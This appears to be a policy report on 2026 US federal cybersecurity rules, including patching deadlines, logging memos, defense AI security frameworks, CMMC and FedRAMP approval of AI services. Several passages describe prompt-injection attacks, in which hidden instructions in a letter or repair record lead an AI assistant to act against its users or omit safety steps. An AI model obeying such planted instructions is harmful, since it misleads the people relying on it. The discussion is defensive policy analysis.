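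FedRAMP responded within a week. It had planned to make its new rules on finding and fixing flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the date to December 7, 2026, and said that providers who follow the rules will meet the directive's expectations. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. FedRAMP also now calls the old monthly scans insufficient. A service that scans on the first of the month could miss a three-day deadline.

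FedRAMP is stricter than CISA on one of the four questions, whether attackers can automate an attack. Providers must assume the answer is yes unless they have evidence that it's no. This rule would have helped agencies too, since CISA hasn't answered the question for more than half of all flaws.

FedRAMP also lets providers reduce a flaw's danger without fully fixing it, as long as attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. This may be easier than patching and can give providers more time when a patch would break something, but it depends on their correctly judging what attackers can do.

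Contractors have no direct duty under the directive unless their contract includes one, according to Inside Privacy, but agencies must review their contracts to see what needs changing. Renegotiating contracts takes time, and attacks can happen in the meantime. In October, Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

### More flaws, but few that attackers use

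The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to a November report by the French technology site Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, which researchers use to search code for mistakes. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

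These figures are the best argument for CISA's approach. The list grows by hundreds of entries a day, so no agency could urgently patch everything on it, and one that tried would waste most of its effort. The job would be manageable if an agency could identify the right 1.4 percent.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is meant to pick out the vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and it is growing more slowly than the total number of vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions by November 27, about one a day, up 45 percent from 224 in 2025. Each agency has to check whether it uses the products listed.

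The catalog probably misses many flaws that attackers use. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws, they exploit about 1,400, more than four times the number CISA added. The comparison is rough, because CISA's additions include some older flaws and VulnCheck may count exploitation differently. Garrity also says evidence of attacks often appears days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw, and Wiley Rein noted that the guidance doesn't cover attacks that begin before a listing.

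The other three questions partly make up for this, because an unlisted flaw must still be patched within three days if the machine is exposed, the attack is automatable and the attacker gains total control. Internal machines are the weak spot, because an intruder with one employee's stolen password can attack them, and their unlisted flaws can stay unpatched for 60 days or until the next upgrade. If AI helps intruders find and use such flaws faster, CISA may have to shorten those deadlines.

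The directive helps protect AI systems mainly by securing the ordinary software around them. On November 18, CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from an organization's applications to AI models, and gave agencies 14 days to fix it. If the benefits agency's assistant used LiteLLM, an intruder might have been able to access its traffic without trying to manipulate the model.

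Hidden instructions in a claimant's letter exploit a model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. The directive applies to flaws with CVE numbers, and this tendency usually has neither a CVE number nor a patch. An agency could meet every deadline in the table and be no better protected against this attack, so it would still need to limit what the assistant's account can do.

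### The 2021 logging rules

Forensic triage depends on good logs. If the Ivanti gateway did not log who connected to it before the patch, an analyst might have nothing to search. Federal agencies have been under orders to improve their logs since 2021, so there is a much longer record of how they responded.

OMB issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The memo ranked agencies on four levels of logging and gave them two years to reach the top one.

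| Level | Due | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | | The agency doesn't fully keep the most important logs |
| EL1, basic | August 2022 | It keeps the most important logs and protects them from tampering |
| EL2, intermediate | February 2023 | It also keeps the next most important logs, in a standard format, and can inspect encrypted traffic |
| EL3, advanced | August 2023 | It keeps logs of every required type, and uses automation and monitoring of user behavior to spot attacks |

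The levels were cumulative, so an agency with excellent automation could still be at EL0 if it lacked one of the basic logs. Under the memo, agencies also had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them quickly, and for 18 months in cheaper cold storage.

GAO checked 23 civilian agencies around the final deadline and reported in December 2023 that only three had reached the advanced level. This is stronger evidence than most of the public record on AI security because OMB had defined the levels in enough detail for an auditor to determine which agencies had met them.

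Despite these results, the memo may have helped, because an agency could improve a great deal and still fall short of a level. OMB later said the memo had improved agencies' foundational capabilities, according to CyberScoop. But GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* says most agencies never reached the top level. Although GuidePoint sells security services to agencies, its account is consistent with GAO's count.

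### Why OMB replaced them

On May 22, 2026, OMB issued M-26-14, which took effect immediately and rescinded the 2021 memo, according to Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026). OMB's main complaint was cost. GuidePoint quotes OMB as saying that some of the old requirements, particularly keeping huge quantities of logs with no clear use, "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

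GuidePoint reports that storage costs rose sharply and that some types of log used up large budgets but were of little use. It adds that the old memo's detailed catalog of what to record was hard to adapt as technology changed.

The new memo concentrates on two purposes. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means watching for attacks as they happen. The second is "threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics", which covers looking for hidden intruders and working out what they did. GuidePoint says the biggest change is that OMB now focuses on the questions an agency must be able to answer from its logs, rather than on what to log.

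That approach suits AI systems. An agency that first asked which files its assistant opened after reading a particular letter would see that it needs to log each document the model reads and each tool it uses.

The drawback is that compliance will be harder to audit. GAO could check whether an agency kept a required type of log, but unless someone runs a practice investigation, it will find it harder to check whether the agency's logs could answer a question no one has asked yet. The new memo does keep a maturity model, now with five levels, according to the contracting news service PubKGroup, so auditors will still have something to measure against.

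PubKGroup also reports that agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, half the period in the old memo, and retrievable for 12. In the SolarWinds attack, the tampered updates started going out in March 2020, and investigators didn't discover them until December. Under the new rule, logs from the first three months of that attack could have been no longer searchable when the investigation began, although agencies could still have retrieved them.

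The trade is probably reasonable, since a six-month rule that agencies can afford to follow protects more systems than a 12-month rule that most can't. But OMB also no longer requires agencies that missed the 2023 deadline to meet it, and they are now planning for a new target nearly five years after the first memo.

Under the new process, CISA was due to publish a reference architecture, a model design for agencies' logging systems, by August 20. Agencies must submit their logging plans after CISA releases it, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. Any delay in the architecture would therefore delay the plans. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that the plans go to both CISA and OMB and must cover the memo's two purposes.

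The patching directive applied before the new logging requirements were in place. When CISA listed the Ivanti flaw on June 11, OMB had already rescinded the old logging rules, and the new architecture wasn't due for another ten weeks. Agencies required to check their gateways for intruders that weekend had to rely on whatever logs they had kept under the 2021 memo.

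## AI on defense networks and in contractors' systems

CISA's patching orders don't cover the military's most important systems. The Defense Department sets its own security rules for those and imposes others on suppliers through contracts. In December 2025, Congress told the department to write security rules specifically for AI. A year later, the department doesn't appear to have published them, and it has suspended the outside inspections that many contractors were due to face from November 2026. Meanwhile, it has been rapidly giving AI tools to its own staff.

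### The framework Congress ordered

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the framework to cover risks including insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and model theft. The framework must also address staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

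If the Army bought an AI system that predicts which trucks will need repairs, the framework would protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code, its training data and the software testers use to evaluate it. It would cover the developer and a cloud company that hosts the model for the Army. It wouldn't cover a tire supplier that uses a commercial chatbot to write its invoices, because the department didn't acquire the chatbot.

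Congress wanted the most capable AI systems to meet the strictest requirements, with protection similar to that of national security systems. That level of protection is hard to meet for a company whose model also serves the public. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development, which gives companies an argument against almost any expensive requirement.

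The Secretary has to amend the department's purchasing rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or take similar action to make the framework binding on contractors. Congress asked for requirements that fit each company's work, so a firm that only stores a model might have fewer duties than the one that trained it.

Neither the framework nor the contract rule has a deadline. The only deadline in section 1513 is for a status update to the congressional defense committees, due within 180 days. *CMMC for AI?*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives that date as June 16, 2026. The framework must include its own timetable, funding sources and measures of progress, so Congress won't have a schedule to hold the department to until the framework is finished.

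The department may well have sent the June update without publishing it, since the law doesn't require publication. In October, a bipartisan Senate bill proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill suggests that some senators want more oversight than they have now, but it doesn't prove that work on section 1513 has stalled, because it deals with commercial models already in use.

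A companion provision, section 1512, covers the department's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it requires a department-wide policy on risks such as data poisoning, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The department also had to review its AI security and report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says the report must identify gaps and recommend any extra powers or resources the department needs. If Congress or the department released the report, it would be the best official account of how well the military protects its AI.

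### How the department approves its own systems

AI systems on defense networks already need an authorization to operate (ATO). In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a new process for granting and maintaining these authorizations. Officials said the department's existing version of the Risk Management Framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work.

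The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. For the truck-repair system, engineers would choose safeguards during design and put them in place during the build. Testers would try to break the system before the Army fully relied on it. Automated monitoring would start when the system joined the network, and security staff would watch the system on dashboards as long as it ran.

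Constant monitoring suits AI because models can change between reviews, but the dashboards will show only what someone has configured them to track. If an attacker hid an instruction in a repair record and the model followed it, the logins, patches and network traffic could all look normal. The announcement described phases and general principles but no tests specific to AI, so those tests would have to come from the policy that section 1512 requires.

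The department can issue AI guidance quickly when it wants to. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development on August 31, 2026, and they took effect eight days later, on September 8, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Drafting them will have taken longer, though, and internal guidance doesn't need the formal rulemaking that a new contract clause usually does.

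### What contractors must do now

Section 1513 tells the Secretary to build on existing security programs as far as possible, and it names one of them, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first Trump administration set up CMMC in 2019 to make sure contractors were protecting the department's sensitive information. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* explains that CMMC made contractors prove they were meeting existing requirements to protect that information, without adding new security requirements.

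The program covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is routine material about a contract that isn't meant for the public. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and includes technical drawings of military equipment. Contractors that hold CUI must meet the 110 requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, which draws on the same control catalog that agencies use.

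The department planned to introduce CMMC in stages.

| Phase | Planned start | What contractors must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | Assess their own security at Level 1 (contract information) or Level 2 (CUI) | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Pass an assessment by an approved outside organization at Level 2 | Suspended July 13, 2026 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Pass a government assessment at Level 3, for the most sensitive work | Suspended along with other future milestones |

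CMMC therefore remains in Phase 1. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which says self-assessments remain mandatory. The department will also carry out some assessments itself. Contractors still have to protect sensitive defense information under a separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012.

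A memo accompanying the suspension told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). If the department revives those requirements, its staff may have to restore them one contract at a time.

### When sensitive information enters an AI tool

Microsoft's *Securing AI in the Defense Industrial Base* describes contractors rapidly adopting chat assistants, custom models and agents. Microsoft sells AI tools to these companies, so it has an interest in reporting rapid adoption, but the claim is plausible. CMMC has no separate controls for these tools and applies to them mainly through the information they handle.

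An engineer at a machine shop that makes fighter jet brackets might paste a drawing marked as CUI into an online chatbot and ask for a list of inspection steps. The chatbot's provider would then hold CUI, and any cloud provider that holds it for a contractor must meet FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent standard. If the chatbot were an ordinary consumer service, the shop would probably have broken the rules, however well it protected its own computers.

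Small companies can find it hard to tell whether a tool qualifies. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessment organizations, describes the steps in its response to the department's review. The contractor must first decide whether its provider counts as a cloud service, with little guidance on how to tell, and then check whether the provider has a valid FedRAMP listing. If not, the contractor must review a large body of evidence to see whether the service is equivalent. A small company whose outside IT firm has set up a chatbot might struggle with the first step.

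The shop could avoid the cloud rule by running a model on its own machines. Those machines would then fall under the 110 requirements, which include access limits, logging and patching. These safeguards would help protect the drawing from an intruder and limit what a manipulated model could do with it.

A software update can undo this work. The Cyber AB warns that adding software or cloud services without strict change control can open unmonitored routes to CUI. If an update gave the shop's office software an AI assistant that could read every folder, the shop's last self-assessment would no longer describe its systems, even if the shop had bought nothing.

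CMMC leaves out other risks because SP 800-171 is about keeping CUI confidential. If an attacker made the chatbot leave out an important inspection step, no drawing would leak, but the shop might ship a weak bracket. Some of the 110 requirements would make that attack harder, but an assessor wouldn't have to test whether the chatbot's answers were right.

The weights of a commercial model also fall largely outside CMMC. They usually aren't CUI, because the developer made them for its own business and not for the government. A thief could therefore steal a model that the military depends on without accessing any information CMMC protects. Section 1513 specifically covers weights, which is one good reason to have an AI framework as well as CMMC.

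### About 2,000 certified firms out of more than 100,000

Davies suspended Phase 2 because she thought it couldn't work on schedule. More than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment, and she told reporters there were only around 100 approved assessors, according to DefenseScoop.

By August 14, about 2,000 contractors had earned a Level 2 certificate, according to The Cyber AB. That is about 2 percent of Davies's total. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment organizations and over 1,100 individual assessors, so the figure of 100 seems to refer to organizations, and the shortage is less extreme than it first sounds.

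The shortage of assessors is still severe. In April, PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* put the number of certificates at about 1,100. If this figure and the earlier one are both running totals, assessors were certifying roughly 225 companies a month, and certifying the rest at that pace would take more than 35 years. The Cyber AB expected the pace to keep rising and thought there would be enough assessors by the end of 2028. Not all companies would have needed certificates on November 10, since the requirement applied when they competed for contracts. The department could have eased the shortage by delaying Phase 2 or limiting it to the most sensitive contracts, without removing the requirement from contracts altogether.

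The department also cited cost. Davies said Phase 2 and later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, based on information from the Small Business Administration. Under Secretary Michael Duffey argued that the pause would keep companies in the defense industry when the military most needed them. In March, GAO had found that the standards might be too difficult and expensive for some small firms, which gives his argument some support. GAO also recommended that the department identify outside factors that could seriously affect CMMC and plan for them. The department agreed with the recommendation and suspended Phase 2 four months later.

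The Cyber AB replied that about 80 percent of the assessment organizations are small businesses that have met the same requirements. This is weak evidence, because companies that assess security professionally should find the requirements easier to meet than a machine shop does.

Its argument against self-assessment is much better. The department created CMMC partly because contractors had been misreporting their compliance. The Cyber AB also admitted that its own self-assessment had been less rigorous than its later practice inspection and government inspection, explaining that IT staff are reluctant to report problems that could make them look bad to their bosses. The Cyber AB would lose its purpose if outside assessments ended, but its account is believable because it involves admitting an embarrassing failure of its own.

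Two surveys published in August reached similar conclusions. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high, but that contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the companies behind the surveys as Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell compliance help to contractors. Both companies benefit when contractors worry, but the department would still be unwise to treat the record scores as evidence that contractors' security is better than ever.

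Davies has also said that CMMC should be more dynamic and depend less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She is right, but a self-assessment also covers only one point in time, so the suspension removed the outside check without fixing this problem. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer who presented the new risk management construct in 2025, opposed loosening the standard.

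The department gave its reform task force 60 days, until September 11, to report. On September 9, officials were still reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half of the responses supported the pause. In late October, the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Davies is due to become National Cyber Director, so someone else may have to carry out the reforms.

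In July, Davies and Duffey didn't rule out canceling CMMC. Canceling it would complicate section 1513, because Congress told the department to extend existing programs such as CMMC where feasible. The department could still use SP 800-171 as the base for its AI framework, but it would need another way to check that AI developers had followed it.

### Speed and assurance in NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI across the military, intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memo aims to speed up the use of advanced AI and to harden it against foreign theft and manipulation.

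The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) argues for adopting AI faster. It says that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed adoption while competitors kept deploying their own AI, and that national security staff have had less advanced models than the public. Another argument, which the memo doesn't make, is that people who can't get a good tool at work may put sensitive material into a less secure one at home.

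The memo also requires agencies to test their AI systems thoroughly. They must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

| Duty | Due | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | Assurance |
| Updated directive on autonomy in weapons | September 3 | Assurance |
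| Roadmap for advanced computing, including an AI test range | September 3 | Both |
| Purchasing processes that bring in new models quickly from several vendors | October 3 | Speed |
| Shared exchanges of data and models | October 3 | Speed |
| Joint strategy with baseline AI security practices | October 3 | Assurance |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | Assurance |

If everyone met the October deadline exactly, an agency could be ready to buy a new model quickly before it had an approved standard for securing or testing one. Agencies had to have faster purchasing processes by the same day that officials had to submit the baseline practices and testing methods. Those two documents then went to White House officials for review before publication.

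Trump's memo also immediately rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI and its associated guidance, although the new governance policy wasn't due for another 90 days. That order was odd, but agencies still had their general security rules and their own AI policies in the meantime.

The rule about changes to models creates a more lasting conflict, because AI developers update their models often, sometimes to fix security flaws. If the government takes two months to approve each update, staff will be using an old model with known weaknesses, but approving updates automatically would mean not checking them at all. A sensible compromise would be to run a fixed version on government servers and put each new version through standard tests before switching to it. That could be quick, but only once the testing methods exist. Buying from several vendors makes the military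 less dependent on any one of them but multiplies the number of versions to test.

Barring vendors from disabling their models makes sense for systems that troops depend on. But a vendor can also use that power to stop someone who has stolen an account, or to shut down a model that is behaving dangerously. The department would need to be able to do both itself, at any hour, before it took that power away. The memo's definition of "controllability" seems to call for this, since it includes monitoring a system and taking corrective action.

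NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memo's main principles will become contract requirements. AI companies could therefore face assurance terms from the memo before the department finishes the section 1513 framework, and then have to adjust when it does.

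EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That seems too harsh a judgment of the memo's security provisions, because they require named officials to produce specific documents by set dates. It is harder to judge how much those documents will slow a purchase that a commander wants quickly.

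### GenAI.mil and its 100,000 agents

The department was already adopting AI quickly before NSPM-11. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. In spring 2026, the number of agents on the platform reportedly passed 100,000 within two weeks.

That number is less alarming than it sounds if most of the agents were simple. Giving a chatbot a maintenance manual and a few standing instructions makes it an agent of a sort, and many people probably made one to try it out and never used it again. The total doesn't distinguish these from agents that can send messages or change supply records, which are riskier because an attacker who manipulates one can cause damage without stealing anyone's password.

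When the department launched GenAI.mil, it said the tools were certified for CUI and for Impact Level 5, a defense cloud standard for sensitive unclassified work. The certification is good evidence that the department had checked the platform's basic security, but it isn't evidence of how anyone approved the agents, which staff built months later. Each agent has its own instructions, files and permissions, any of which could be unsafe even on a secure platform.

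The department couldn't have reviewed 100,000 agents one by one in two weeks. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person about 48 years of full-time work. The department could instead approve whole classes of agent. An agent that only answers questions from documents its user can already open could run under the platform's own authorization. One that can act on other systems would need a named owner, narrow permissions and a test with hidden instructions before anyone used it for real work. The department could then tell Congress how many agents are in the second group and how many have passed the test.

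## Federal approval of commercial AI cloud services

The Defense Department suspended outside inspections of its contractors partly because there were too few assessors. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) had a similar bottleneck in civilian government and tried to clear it by changing its review process. FedRAMP, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), reviews the security of a commercial cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Most commercial AI assistants run in the cloud, so agencies usually need this review before they can use one.

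FedRAMP's final review took more than a year in late 2024 and less than 30 days by September 2025. GSA attributes the drop to a new process called FedRAMP 20x, but the review time had dropped before 20x approved its first service.

### The older route

FedRAMP calls the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. Suppose a company wants to sell a cloud-based assistant to the benefits agency. The route has four main steps:

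1. The company documents its service and explains how it meets each control that FedRAMP requires at that security level.
2. An independent assessor tests the controls and reports which ones work.
3. An agency acts as sponsor, reviews the evidence and signs an authorization to operate (ATO) for its own use of the service.
4. The sponsor sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, whose staff review the package and list the service on a public marketplace.

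Other agencies can then reuse the package, but each has to sign its own ATO. FedRAMP stresses that the sponsor doesn't accept the risk for the whole government.

Companies had trouble finding sponsors. The sponsor pays for the first review and later agencies benefit from it, so every agency has a reason to wait for another to sponsor. In its review of fiscal 2025, FedRAMP (2025) quotes a trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, as saying that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

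Approved companies also needed permission for significant changes. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, said getting it took four to 12 months, long enough for an AI developer to release several models. FedRAMP admitted that its requirements had pushed companies to build separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than their commercial products.

### What 20x changes

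GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the older route's written description with Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that a company must show it achieves. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for companies to change their systems, wherever reasonable, by installing a new, version-controlled copy instead of editing the live system. To show that it does this, a company could run an hourly program that compares the live system with the approved copy and records any difference, rather than write a paragraph about its change procedures as it might have under the older route.

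FedRAMP links that indicator to seven familiar SP 800-53 controls, including the one on change control. The main difference is the evidence, which companies must supply in a format that both people and software can read.

The rules FedRAMP published in June 2026 sort services into four classes. They also replace the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's ATO, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

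| Class | Older level | Automated checks for each indicator | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; this is a new entry level | Optional | A recent one from another program, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit |
| B | Low | At least one recommended | By a FedRAMP-recognized assessor within the past three months |
| C | Moderate | At least two required | Same as Class B |
| D | High | At least four required | Same as Class B |

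Under these rules, the company must also have checked its whole package within the seven days before it applies (FedRAMP, 2026). That is a big improvement on a security plan that may be months out of date when someone reads it. The automation rule for Class C is also stricter than in the pilot, when, according to AWS, companies had to automate checks for at least 70 percent of the indicators.

Companies don't need a sponsor for 20x. FedRAMP also opened two temporary sponsor-free routes under Rev5 in August 2026, one for companies that had lost their sponsors and one for those that had already passed a readiness review. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* says FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to end existing Rev5 approvals by December 31, 2028.

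FedRAMP has also begun letting companies notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission first. The benefits agency should get security fixes sooner, but it could receive a new model before anyone there has tested it.

### Priority for AI assistants

The government has tried twice to prioritize AI services for approval. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced a scheme for emerging technology, starting with generative AI. FedRAMP withdrew it in January 2025, after President Trump took office and rescinded several Biden-era orders. In August 2025, on the recommendation of its board and the Chief Information Officers Council, FedRAMP introduced a new scheme for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely.

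FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria. The service must:

- have business features such as single sign-on and access based on a person's role
- keep customer data separate, including anything a model learns from it
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's recommendation
- be available through GSA's main purchasing program
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

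None of these criteria concerns attacks on the model itself, such as instructions hidden in a document.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to qualify, in September 2025, and is the only one FedRAMP names on its priority page. OpenAI planned to complete approval at the Low level by early November. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* argues that the criteria rule out most applicants and that priority changes only the order of review. Knox sells a competing route into the federal market, so it has an interest in playing down the scheme.

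Its first objection is fair, because a small company would struggle to show demand from five large agencies before it could sell to them. But besides moving prioritized services up the queue, FedRAMP offered them extra help before submission, accepted their packages outside the normal window, and let them into the second 20x pilot, which was closed to most companies.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by November 3, 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, had the first full Class C certification. ChatGPT had a pilot certification at Class C, a higher level than OpenAI had first planned, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B. Anthropic had a product in the certification process.

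### What each duration counts

FedRAMP and GSA have published several figures for how long approval takes, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years | FedRAMP's estimate for the entire older route, at the start of fiscal 2025 | Finding a sponsor |
| More than a year, sometimes nearly two | Final authorization at the start of fiscal 2025 | Preparation, outside assessment and the sponsor's ATO |
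| About five weeks in July 2025; under 30 days by September | FedRAMP's final review | The same earlier steps, and each later agency's own ATO |
| More than 17 months | GSA's announcement of 20x to the first full Class A certification | This is the time it took to build the program, so it says nothing about one company's wait |

The drop from more than a year to less than 30 days is a fair comparison because both figures cover the final review. It doesn't mean that a company can start from nothing and win approval in a month. If the final review used to take one of the two to three years and now takes one month, the older route would still take roughly 13 to 25 months, with all but one month spent before FedRAMP's final review begins.

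The two-month limit for prioritized AI services can also mislead. It applies to the company, which must be able to meet the requirements in that time. FedRAMP doesn't promise to finish its review by then, though Knox describes the limit as a 60-day path to approval.

Approvals also rose. FedRAMP approved 144 services in fiscal 2025, 131 through Rev5 and 13 through the first 20x pilot. (FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists the same total but 12 from the pilot.) The previous year's total was 49, according to GovWhitePapers.

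The 2025 total includes a one-time gain, because nearly 90 services were already waiting when the year began. 77 new services entered the Rev5 process that year, and 131 left it. FedRAMP couldn't keep approving services at that rate unless many more applied.

### Where the time saving came from

The dates don't support crediting FedRAMP 20x with faster approvals. GSA (2025) says its modernization effort "led to the launch of FedRAMP 20x" and that as a result approvals took about five weeks instead of more than a year. But FedRAMP (2025) reported in June 2025 that Rev5 reviews were taking 30 days or less, and the first 20x approvals didn't come until late July. Rev5 packages, which didn't use automated evidence, made up 91 percent of the year's approvals.

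Extra staff can't explain how FedRAMP cleared its backlog either, since GovWhitePapers reports that the program lost 50 staff and about half its budget over roughly the same period. FedRAMP did move nearly all its remaining staff to reviews and set most other work aside. That helped, but an agency can't do it every year without neglecting its other work.

The other explanation is that FedRAMP narrowed its review. Its board allowed reviewers to focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove all risk themselves. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP PMO in 2026* describes this as the end of a "triple check" in March 2025, after which FedRAMP confirmed that packages were complete and left the detailed review to agencies.

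FedRAMP's reasoning is sound but incomplete. An assessor had already tested each Rev5 service and a sponsor had already accepted the risk, so a third detailed review may have found little. But a later agency that assumes FedRAMP has checked everything now has less protection than it thinks. It isn't clear how much security the old review added. The best test would be to compare how many serious flaws turned up later in services approved before and after the change.

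The mix of applicants matters more for 20x than for Rev5. The largest group in the first 20x pilot sold compliance software, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. These companies know the rules unusually well, so their results may not predict how a typical AI developer would do.

The first pilot ran short of reviewers. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages by August 18, 2025, but had reviewed only 13 when the pilot ended in September. A government shutdown then stopped work until November 13, so the remaining companies waited at least 87 days. The shutdown accounted for about half of that wait. The rest was ordinary queuing, because software could check the evidence but people still had to judge the quality of the checks.

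The second pilot drew 14 packages. FedRAMP (2025) announced the pilot's first participants on December 10, 2025, and approved them 86 days later, on March 6, 2026. That period includes some of the companies' own preparation. FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to everyone at the Low and Moderate levels by the end of March, but did so on August 31, five months late.

Perplexity's listing is dated October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). FedRAMP therefore approved its first full Class C certification within 58 days of opening the class. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Perplexity could have been preparing for months. Nearly 100 products had started the 20x process by early November, and their completion times will be much better evidence of whether automation saves time.

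In its review of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) says reviews went significantly faster when packages had a consistent machine-readable format and clear criteria for failing a check. It doesn't say how many days this saved.

### Objections to 20x

Assessors liked working closely with FedRAMP in the second pilot but said it wasn't clear how deeply or broadly they had to test. FedRAMP agreed that assessors needed more guidance and wanted to build a community where they share methods. Its 2026 rules set a minimum number of automated checks, which helps a little, but a company could reach that number with two checks that are easy to pass. Assessors still need to agree on what makes a check good enough.

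In the first pilot, FedRAMP set few limits on how companies presented their evidence, and the packages ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". It now requires standard data formats, which make packages easier to compare but don't show whether a company has measured the right thing.

*The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, by A-LIGN, a company that performs these assessments, argues that automation makes FedRAMP different but not necessarily easier. FedRAMP partly agrees, having found that companies had to involve their engineers heavily, but it says they no longer have to rush to finish paperwork before an audit. That should suit an AI developer with a large engineering team, but a small company that has always hired consultants to write its documents may have more difficulty with FedRAMP 20x.

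Class A raises a different concern because its requirements are much lighter. A company can qualify with a recent SOC 2 audit and evidence on seven indicators, which cover practices such as logging changes and restricting network traffic. FedRAMP means Class A to be temporary, and recommends that agencies not authorize a service at this level for more than 12 months unless the company is actively seeking a higher class. But the recommendation isn't binding, and a company could be "seeking" a higher class for a long time.

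### What an agency must still do

Certification covers the company's service, but the agency still has to secure its own use of it. FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue an ATO for a cloud service alone. The benefits agency would instead authorize its own system, which includes the assistant, the claims database it can search and the caseworkers' accounts. The agency must follow the company's guide to secure settings, put its own controls in place, sign the ATO and send FedRAMP a copy.

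Two agencies could buy the same certified assistant and face very different risks, depending on which files each lets it open.

The agency also has limited power to require more information from the company. FedRAMP (2026) bars agencies from requiring extra security information unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This stops dozens of agencies from each sending a company its own questionnaire, which was a burden. But if the package didn't include the company's test results on hidden instructions, the benefits agency would need that finding before it could require them, though it could still run its own tests.

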